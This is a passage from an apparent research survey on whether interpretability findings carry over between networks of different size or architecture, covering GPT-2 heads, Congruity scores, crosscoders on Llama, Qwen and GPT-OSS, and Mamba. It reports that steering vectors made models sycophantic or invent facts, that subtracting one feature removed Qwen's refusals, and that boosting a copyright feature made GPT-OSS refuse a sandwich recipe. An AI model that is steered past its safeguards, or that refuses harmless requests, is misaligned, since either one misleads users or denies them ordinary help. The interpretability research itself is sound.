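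Matching heads by number would fail here because head 9 of layer 9 is a name mover in Small and an induction head in Medium. A second page, Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, avoids this by matching heads by role and relative depth, with "the name mover heads at relative depth 0.6–0.8" as an example. That range still leaves out one of Small's three name movers, which is in layer 10 of 12, at a relative depth of at least 0.83. A functional test such as the copying test is safer because it doesn't depend on position.

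### Variables defined by role

The role variable used for checkpoints is the combined effect of all the heads that do one job, so it also works when the number of heads differs. Small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token and Medium's has 1,024, so we can't compare the heads' raw outputs. But both models use the same vocabulary, so we can let $m$ be how much the name movers together raise the right name's logit relative to the other name's.

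Suppose a small network has three name mover heads that each contribute 1, and a large one has six that each contribute 0.5. Then $m = 3$ in both. Removing one head lowers $m$ by 1 in the small network and by 0.5 in the large one, but setting $m$ to 0 has the same effect in both.

This works only if the rest of the network responds to the total, not to how the heads divide it. An experimenter can set $m$ to 1 in the large network by setting one head to 1 and the others to 0, or by setting all six to $1/6$. If a later head reads only the first of the six, the outputs will differ, so "set $m$ to 1" doesn't specify a single experiment. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so the condition is plausible for their direct effect on the logits. It's less plausible for indirect effects, because later heads can read what individual name movers have written.

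With roles as variables, a clear candidate for a selection node between Small and Medium is at the heads that, in both models, lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. In Small, on net they lower the logit of the right name, so patching them raises the model's score. In Medium, the head attends to the repeated name, and patching it lowers the score more than patching any other head. Applying the result from Small to Medium would therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of patching.

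The selection node therefore belongs on the variable for where the heads attend. The step from attention to output needs no node, except perhaps for a difference in strength. An experiment that sets the attention by hand removes the function that differs between the models, so its result should carry over much better. The shared graph has to include the arrows of both models, because where Medium's head attends depends mostly on different heads from those that guide the name movers.

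Merullo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Medium on another task, where the model must name the colour of one of three objects. Medium got 49.6% right. Its inhibition heads gave a noisy signal, and the head that pushes tokens down was nearly inactive. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the head that pushes tokens down gave 78.1%. They didn't run the same experiment in Small, which does poorly on this task, so the result isn't a direct test of transport. But they knew from the circuit in Small which kinds of head to change and in which direction.

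Finding the heads that fill a role may become harder as networks grow. In a preliminary look at the two largest GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the name task with the ten for the colour task. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads in both models were mover heads. A researcher may have to work out a large model's alignment map again for each task.

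### Comparing algorithms without stating them

Identifying roles by hand takes a lot of work in each network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm.

They define an interpretation as a simple causal model that matches a network's circuit under corresponding interventions, and an implementation as any network that the interpretation describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with a sample:

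1. Find components in each network that don't matter for the task, and alter them to make variants. Each variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second, run all three on the same inputs, and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, in whichever direction is worse.
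4. Record a 1 if the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of the other network, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of 1s for the two networks, the score is

$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

The score is 1 when the variants of the two networks are thoroughly mixed, because each comparison is then equally likely to go either way and both shares are 0.5. It is 0 when every variant is closer to its sibling, which makes both shares 1.

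Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for duplicates, for instance by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking for repeats.

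Each of six algorithms was compiled into a transformer, and 100 variants of each transformer were trained under a constraint that preserved the algorithm. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight heads, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm and low between networks with different ones. The four sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the two that find duplicates. The method can therefore detect the same algorithm in networks of different sizes, and intermediate scores seem to reflect partial similarity.

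For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by patching heads outside the known circuit with activations from prompts in which the names were swapped, and measured distances on 200 sentences. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues, who found the same algorithm across Pythia sizes.

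Models in one family also share their training data and most of their design, so a high score within a family may partly reflect what they share. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports a similar pattern for comparing numbers, where circuits are consistent across sizes of Qwen but qualitatively different in other families. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* calls it a common mistake to claim that a mechanism generalises after testing only different sizes of one family.

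### What a high score leaves open

Two networks can have a high Congruity score even when some of their mechanisms differ. In the two-unit examples, a linear regression converts the source's activations into those of the reweighted network without error, because $3h_1 + h_2$ is a linear function of the same two units. The distance is therefore zero, but the diagram still needs a selection node on the output.

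GPT-2 shows the same problem. Sun and Toneva treat Small and Medium as having the same circuit, and GPT-2 models scored at least 0.73 on average when compared with each other. But the heads that push a name down have opposite effects in the two models. The score also comes without an alignment map, so an experimenter can't tell from it which heads to change. It is a reason to draw one graph for both networks, but finding the selection nodes still takes an experiment on each role.

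The formula can also miss a difference between the two networks, because it adds $p_1$ and $p_2$ together. Suppose variants of the first network are 0.1 apart, variants of the second are 1.4 apart, and every variant of one is at distance 1 from every variant of the other. Then $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0, so the score is a perfect 1, although the two groups are easy to tell apart. This could happen with a small network that has few spare heads and a large one that has many. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the difference.

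### Coarser descriptions and weaker comparisons

Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that relate activations to algorithms. In simplified form, the upper bound on the distance between two interpretations is

$$d(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{errors}.$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' activations. Each $\kappa$, called interpretive compression, is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. The errors account for differences between the networks' outputs and for information about the circuits that the activations don't capture. If $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.1, the errors total 0.1 and each $\kappa$ is 0.2, the interpretations are at most 0.6 apart. If each $\kappa$ is 3 instead, the bound rises to 6.2, and similar activations are almost no evidence that the algorithms are similar.

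The lower bound applies when the activations differ by more than the errors can explain. The interpretations must then differ by at least the excess divided by a constant. The constant is large when a small change to a circuit can cause a large change in its activations. With an excess of 1, the interpretations must be at least 0.5 apart if the constant is 2, but only at least 0.01 apart if it is 100.

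The level of description determines $\kappa$. At one extreme, the interpretation is the complete circuit, which has a single implementation, so $\kappa$ is 0 and hardly any two networks are equivalent. At the other, the interpretation is one step from input to output, and every network with the right outputs implements it. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level of description, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. In Congruity, choosing which components to alter fixes the level.

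This may explain why GPT-2 and Pythia score only 0.13 even though both detect the repeated name, pass that information on and copy the other name. The two families share an algorithm if it is described as those three steps. A finer description that includes the heads that make a name less likely would distinguish the families, but it would also distinguish GPT-2 Small from GPT-2 Medium. The same trade-off arises with modular addition.

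### Backup heads

Some of a larger network's extra heads may be backups, which matter only when other heads fail. GPT-2 Small already has some. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the difference in logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these to the circuit as "backup name movers" and guessed that the model had developed them because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without any dropout, so a network trained without it may still have backups.

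Let a small network have no backups and compute $y = m$, where $m$ is the name movers' total, equal to 3 on every ordinary prompt. In the large network, a backup $b$ replaces 95% of whatever is missing:

$$b = 0.95\,(3 - m), \qquad y = m + b.$$

Setting $m$ to 0 gives 0 in the small network and 2.85 in the large one. To put both networks in one diagram, we can treat the small network as having a backup that always outputs 0, and place a selection node on $b$.

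With the two copying nodes $A$ and $B$ in the first section, recordings from the target were enough to correct the prediction because they showed that $B$ was stuck. Here $b$ is 0 on every ordinary prompt whether or not the target has a backup, so recordings would help only if the name movers happened to be inactive on some prompts. Otherwise, the effect of the ablation isn't transportable, and someone has to run an experiment on the large network or work out the backup's function from its weights.

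There are two sensible ways to handle this, depending on the purpose:

- To find out what happens when the whole role is missing, count the backups as part of the role and ablate everything together. This requires finding them first, by removing the main heads and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did.
- To predict what happens when only the main heads fail, keep the backups as a separate variable with an arrow from the main heads.

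A circuit that reproduces normal behaviour may still predict ablations badly. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results agreed closely when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads with a given role. But when they searched for the sets that made the results differ most, the gap reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. If the graph of Small is incomplete in this way, predictions for Medium based on it may be wrong even where the two models share the same mechanisms.

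Compensation also occurs in ordinary runs of some models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so ablating a component probably removes some of the correction too. The pattern appeared across model sizes, but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 Small and a large Llama model are therefore likely to differ in this way even if size has no effect.

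### Whether size can be a local change

A difference in size can be a local change if someone builds the larger network from the smaller one. They can, for instance, add a head with all-zero output weights to a trained network, which leaves the network's function unchanged, and then train only that head. The diagram then has a single selection node, on the new head, whose function in the source is the constant 0.

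Padding the smaller network with components that output 0 likewise gives networks of any two sizes a common graph, at least for heads and layers. But GPT-2 Medium was trained separately rather than grown from GPT-2 Small, so each extra head needs a selection node, and so does practically every head that has a nominal partner.

Size also combines several training factors. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M, but it has 16 layers of 8 heads, compared with 24 layers of 16 heads. In the graphs that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, Pythia-1B has 10,009 edges and Pythia-410M has 80,581. A claim about scale has to specify whether it concerns parameters, width, depth or the number of heads.

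When mechanisms are described by their roles, a change in network size may affect only a few of them. Some of the differences are probably in strength. For example, Trott found that previous-token heads are stronger in larger networks. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the best-supported selection node represents where the heads that suppress a name attend, though other roles may need nodes too.

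## Two networks with different architectures

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium have the same kinds of parts, so padding the smaller one with components that output 0 gives them a common graph. Padding doesn't help when the networks have different kinds of parts. For example, Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no attention heads. Even two transformers from different companies may split text into different tokens and use unrelated axes. One solution is to define variables by their role, but finding them takes a lot of manual work in each network. A crosscoder automates the search for shared variables, using recorded activations.

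### One dictionary for both networks

The studies of checkpoints used crosscoders on snapshots of one model, but the method works for any two networks that process the same text. Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be their activations at the same point in the text. The crosscoder computes a list of feature activations $f$ and uses it to reconstruct both:

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(\tfrac12(E^Ax^A + E^Bx^B)\right), \qquad \hat x^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

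TopK keeps the strongest activations and sets the rest to 0. Training adjusts the encoders $E$ and the directions $d$ to make the reconstructions accurate. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that each feature has a single activation on a token but a separate direction in each model. The two networks can therefore have different numbers of activations per layer.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply this method to models with different architectures. They compared two pairs:

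- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba;
- GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its much larger R1 model.

The dataset for each pair of models contains 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The two models sometimes split the same text into different tokens. If one has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. It completely aligned over 99% of 1,000 test texts.

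Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both networks reduces two errors while counting only once towards the limit on active features. Researchers look for exclusive features afterwards by checking whether a feature's direction in one network is much longer than its direction in the other. This check rarely separates exclusive features cleanly from shared ones. Among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, Llama's direction made up only 89% of the combined length on average.

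Jiralerspong and Bricken instead split the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can read from and write to only the first model, 5% only the second, and 90% both models. A feature exclusive to one model has a direction of exactly zero in the other.

### A test with known concepts

To check whether the method finds real differences, the paper used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Two models shared most of the concepts, and 102 belonged to only one model (2.5% for each). To imitate a different architecture, a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) moved the second model's concepts to new directions. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.8.

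The split dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or a variant with designated shared features did. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the split dictionary shortened the delay.

It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that the crosscoder assigned to one model, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a spurious one. The tradeoff is less attractive for a selection diagram, because each false positive adds a variable that one network supposedly lacks.

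The test is also easier than the real problem in one respect, because every concept in it either belongs to a model or doesn't, and a single affine map connects all the shared concepts. Nobody knows whether this is true of Llama and Qwen.

### Steering vectors carried from Llama to Qwen

If the shared features really correspond, they should make it possible to translate an intervention from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three steering vectors that make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. They had found these vectors without the crosscoder, and no single feature came close to matching any of them (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). To translate a vector $v^A$, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

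$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original vector.

All three translations worked in the published examples. With the fact-inventing vector, both models made up Nobel Prize winners. The sycophantic vector produced very similar flattery in both models. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, so its effects were related but not the same.

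This is an alignment map for an intervention, like the one needed to move an honesty vector out of GPT-4 in the earlier example. However, the evidence consists of sample answers and concerns averages of ten features, so it doesn't show that each feature has the same effect in both models. The features that best matched the fact-inventing vector included formal writing and corporate language, which suggests that the translation is fairly loose.

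Within a model family, a simpler method may be enough. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports using a linear map to transfer steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. The transferred vectors usually had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. The method works only if the two models' output vocabularies have a similar geometric layout.

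### Features found in only one model

With real models there is no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken designed an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's matching. They trained a separate affine map between the two models' activations and used it to translate a feature's direction. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". A language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Exclusive features from the split dictionary mostly scored 5, whereas many from the ordinary crosscoder scored 1.

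A score of 5 shows that this particular translation failed, which can happen for several reasons. A Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen fell into the same repetition with a feature that the judge rated as fully shared. A random sample of features with the top score included hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django in Qwen, although both models can surely write about all of these topics.

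The most interesting exclusive features were political. Adding one Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and subtracting it made Qwen answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests that it normally refuses. A Llama feature made that model assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. How reliably the crosscoder found such features varied over five training runs with a split dictionary:

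| Feature | Exclusive to | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the CCP | Qwen | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 |
| China's lending and "debt traps" | Qwen | 3 of 5 |
| Status of Taiwan | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Status of Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 of 5 |

In the second pair, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the requested text instead of reproducing it. Another feature made GPT-OSS-20B identify itself as ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had its own CCP feature, which Jiralerspong and Bricken describe as a replication. The replication is weak because the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen3-8B.

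### Placing features in a selection diagram

A shared feature is a candidate for a variable that both networks have, but it isn't quite a variable of either one yet, because the crosscoder computes its activation from both. If a feature's encoder gives 4 for Llama and 0 for Qwen, the crosscoder averages them and records an activation of 2 for both models (if TopK keeps it). To run an experiment on Qwen alone, a researcher needs a way to compute the feature's activation from Qwen's activations only, and has to check that the result agrees with the joint value.

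If a shared feature has different effects in the two networks, the selection node belongs on the components that take it as input. Finding such a difference requires an intervention, such as adding the feature at a comparable strength in both networks and comparing the outputs. Which strengths are comparable depends on scale, and in the doubled two-unit network a change of scale alone moved the node.

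A difference in when a feature is active is harder to see, because each feature has a single activation for both networks. The crosscoder therefore can't directly represent a feature that responds to more prompts in one of them. In the earlier example, a medical feature also responds to mild wording in the target. A crosscoder could describe it with one shared feature for plainly medical prompts and one exclusive feature for mildly worded ones. The two networks compute the same variable differently, but the exclusive feature makes it look as if the source lacks a variable. One warning sign would be an exclusive feature that points in nearly the same direction as a shared one.

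A common diagram can represent a truly exclusive feature $e$ as a constant in the network that lacks it, with a selection node on it, just as it can for a backup head that only one network has. Suppose $e$ is Qwen's CCP feature, and after researchers patch some shared feature, Qwen refuses 80% of questions when $e$ is active and 10% when it isn't. If $e$ is always 0 in Llama and the other relevant mechanisms are the same, reweighting predicts that Llama will refuse 10%. Transport from Llama to Qwen fails because Llama experiments never include a case with $e$ active, and Llama has no direction along which a researcher could switch it on.

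The assumption that $e$ is constant is weak. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a model's representation, not the concepts it has. Llama may well represent the party's positions with several features together. In their results, both exclusive parts contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety training, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. Treating each of these features as constant in the other model would add selection nodes for differences that may not exist.

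Even a perfectly matched feature shows only that something in both networks is active on the same inputs. One network might compute it from a keyword and the other from the topic of the whole paragraph, and later layers might use it in different ways. The crosscoder reads one layer of each network, so it supplies variables but no arrows between them. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits in Mamba and a transformer and reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23.

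### The size of the exclusive part

The number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different two networks are, because the researcher chooses how many there can be. A 5% share gives each model about 6,550 exclusive features, and training favors using them whether or not that many differences exist. If Llama had only 500 real differences from the other model, more than nine-tenths of its exclusive features would represent something else.

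The share affects which features the crosscoder finds. With a share of 1%, it found the broad features for CCP alignment and American exceptionalism but none of the narrower ones about Taiwan, Hong Kong or lending. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares shares of 3%, 5% and 10% among 48 crosscoders.

Two networks may also use exclusive parts of equal size very differently. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies a crosscoder to the vision models DINO and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks of features and 2,048 exclusive to each model. It then checks whether the crosscoder recovers the blocks that a separate dictionary found in each model. The crosscoder recovered 82% of DINO's blocks, and 73% of those were in DINO's exclusive part. It recovered only 53% of CLIP's, mostly in the shared part. CLIP's features may be a subset of DINO's,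 or they may just be harder to recover.

The size of the whole dictionary matters too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier comparison of 283 features in Mamba with 170 in a transformer because the dictionaries had different sizes. With 1,024 features in each dictionary, 115 of Mamba's responded selectively to market conditions, compared with 20 of the transformer's. Both models classified those conditions no better than chance, so Mamba's extra selective features evidently didn't help.

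### Pairs that share their training data

None of the differences that Jiralerspong and Bricken found between Llama and Qwen can be attributed to architecture, because both models are transformers of about the same size and they also differ in training data, tokeniser, post-training (the later stages that turn a model into an assistant) and seed. The political and copyright features look much more like products of data or post-training than of the number of layers, though Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the features' origin.

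In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was an ordinary "dense" transformer and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of several alternative MLPs. Using a crosscoder, they found 18,940 shared features, as well as 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture. They conclude that the mixture learns fewer, more specialised features.

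The counts of shared and exclusive features depend on the doubtful assumption that the two models use the same axes. With an ordinary crosscoder, many "shared" features had directions in the two models that were nearly at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the method overestimates what is shared, and their improved crosscoder forced a set of shared features to have identical directions in both models. But separately trained networks may not use the same axes, so a feature can have the same role in both and still have different directions. In the two-unit example, $x_2$ has exactly the same role in both networks, but its direction is $(0,1)$ in the source and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the rotated network, a cosine similarity of −0.71. Comparing two dense models trained from different seeds would have shown how many "exclusive" features appear without any difference in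 architecture.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) included that baseline in an earlier comparison of Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba is a state-space model. Each layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state, and updates it with every token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the token with the three before it. Both models used the same tokeniser and training data.

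Wang, Ge and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on each layer of both models and ran them on a million tokens. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then repeated this with two easier targets:

| What the Pythia features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
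| Dictionaries for a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.74 |

The match falls 0.19 short of perfect even when the network stays the same. A new seed adds 0.05 to the shortfall, and the change of architecture adds just 0.02 more. Neurons, by contrast, showed almost no match between the two architectures. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, and complex features matched less well even between seeds.

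This is much better evidence about architecture than the comparison of Llama and Qwen. It suggests that most features found in Pythia are good candidates for common variables. But it is only evidence about activity, and transformers and Mamba differ more clearly in how they move information between tokens.

### Where each architecture stores an association

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained seven architectures on one small task. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the correct answer is that key's value. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. All the models had two layers and the same overall design, except that Mamba had no MLPs.

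For each model, they replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original activations at a single token, at the input to the second layer, and measured the probability of the correct answer. These are the results for the widest models:

| Architecture | Unchanged | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
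|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer stores the key at the value's position in the first layer and looks it up in the second, as an induction head does. Based, which combines short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less compute, does the same with different components, so the transformer's result applies to it almost exactly. The same result would predict nearly complete recovery at the value in Mamba, but there is almost none. Mamba has already put the answer at the final key by the second layer.

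Arora and colleagues found that Mamba's first layer does associate keys with values. In nine of the ten models that learned the task reasonably well, the short convolution carried the key to the token after the value. In the example, the link between A and 2 is stored at C. Wang, Ge and colleagues had found the same one-token delay in the Mamba language model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the small task.

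If the variable is "the stored association", both networks have it and share a graph from the key to the association to the answer, although their alignment maps point to different tokens and different parts of a layer. If the variables are activations at particular tokens, the two graphs have different arrows. An experiment described as "restore the association" may therefore carry over from a transformer to Mamba, but one described as "restore the activations at the value" does not.

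Architecture doesn't fully determine the location either. One narrower Mamba model retrieved in the second layer, where restoring the key's own token recovered 70.9%. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives another reason to expect width to matter, since it finds that Mamba's state and activations must both grow with the vocabulary for recall to keep working.

Larger models also show similar behaviour with partly different internals, though the comparison is less controlled. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared transformers, Mamba models and hybrids with about a billion parameters each, all of which could infer a task from examples. They averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, then added the averages from the most important heads while the model processed prompts without examples. On tasks such as naming a country's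 capital, this helped the transformers and the original Mamba but had little effect on its successor, Mamba2. In the hybrids, most of the benefit came from the attention heads.

They suggest that Mamba2 uses a different mechanism, but the models also differed in their training data and in the size of the variables. The original Mamba has no separate heads, so they treated each layer as one head, whereas Mamba2-type layers have dozens. Intervening on "the top 2% of heads" therefore means something different in each model.

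### Changing one part of an architecture

Two architectures that differ in only one part may still differ more widely in mechanism. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) identifies the convolution as the main difference between Mamba and transformers. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models without the convolution, and these models failed to learn the key-value task at all.

On a second task, where a random grammar generates the text and related tokens needn't be adjacent, the widest such model still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. But it now stored the association at the value and looked it up in the second layer, much like a transformer. Removing the convolution before training had changed where the model stored the association and spread the computation over two layers, so a selection node on the convolution alone would not describe the difference.

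Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are a better-controlled pair of large models than Llama and Qwen. Both have 7 billion parameters and trained on 6 trillion tokens, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls the comparison between them largely clean. Its results are about performance. The hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones, reached the same accuracy with significantly fewer training tokens. A crosscoder for this pair would be far more informative about architecture than one for Llama and Qwen, especially if a second Olmo 3, trained from a new seed, were included for comparison.

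*Attention to Mamba* (2026) comes even closer to a local change. Its student model has Pythia's architecture, except that components based on Mamba replace the attention part of each layer. If a developer also copied Pythia's trained weights into the other parts and froze them, the diagram would have selection nodes only on the replacements, as it would for a single new head added to a frozen network.

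## Whether two networks can share one causal graph

The transformer and Mamba share a causal graph for the key-value task only if the graph's variable is "the stored association" rather than the activation at a particular token. As with the other kinds of pair, the shared graph usually belongs to a simpler causal model that both networks implement, each through its own alignment map. The selection nodes attach to the variables of that simpler model. This works only if researchers discover the alignment map in a network rather than invent it, which is hard to guarantee.

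### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simple causal model matches a detailed one under corresponding interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common language for interpretability methods, from patching to steering. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the simple model. For every variable $X$ of $H$, the alignment map specifies:

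- a set $\Pi_X$ of the network's variables, which doesn't overlap with the set for any other variable of $H$;
- a function $\pi_X$ that turns the values in this set into a value of $X$.

The functions $\pi_X$ together give a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the simple model. Let $\omega(i)$ be the intervention on $H$ that corresponds to an intervention $i$ on the network. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if

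$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every such $i$, where the subscript means the state after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. Geiger and colleagues break this kind of simplification down into dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. If several neurons jointly represent several variables, the researcher first rewrites the layer in new axes, as in the rotated two-unit network.

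Suppose networks A and B each have three inputs. Network A has three hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $h_3 = x_3$, and outputs $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$. Network B has two, $k_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $k_2 = x_3$, and outputs $y = k_1 + 2k_2$. Let $s$ be $h_1 + h_2$ in A and $k_1$ in B. Both networks then have the same simple graph, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause $s$, and $s$ and $x_3$ cause $y$. The function for $s$ is the same in both networks, but the function for $y$ is $s + x_3$ in A and $s + 2x_3$ in B, so the selection diagram has one selection node, which points to $y$.

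An interchange intervention tests whether an alignment map is right. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but fixes one variable at the value it takes on a donor input. The same operation in the simple model gives a predicted output. With base $(1,2,3)$ and donor $(4,5,6)$, the operation changes $s$ from 3 to 9, so the prediction is $9 + 3 = 12$ for A and $9 + 6 = 15$ for B. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the donor run gives 12 in A, and copying $k_1$ gives 15 in B, as predicted. A claim that $h_1$ alone represents $s$ would fail the test, because copying only $h_1$ gives $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$ instead of 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-donor pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

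*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searches for an alignment map by trying different locations in the network for each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which learns an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that maximises the accuracy.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this to interventions between networks. Each network has its own matrix $Q$ that takes its activations into a shared space. The experimenter copies some coordinates from one network to the other there, then converts the result back. For two layers of equal size,

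$$h_1' = Q_1^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_1h_1 + D\,Q_2h_2\big),$$

where $h_1$ comes from the receiving network, $h_2$ comes from the donor, and $D$ picks out the coordinates to copy. Ten networks need only ten matrices, whereas one-way maps between all pairs would number 90. Grant compared small recurrent networks and transformers trained on counting tasks, and found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. The method also revealed a mismatch between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic.

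A successful copy is good evidence that both networks have a usable version of the variable. It's weaker evidence that the surrounding mechanisms match, because training adjusts the matrices until the outputs are as expected.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a single network can match more than one simple model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR. For example, "either one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are algorithms with different intermediate variables.

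Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every circuit in the network and ran it with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.
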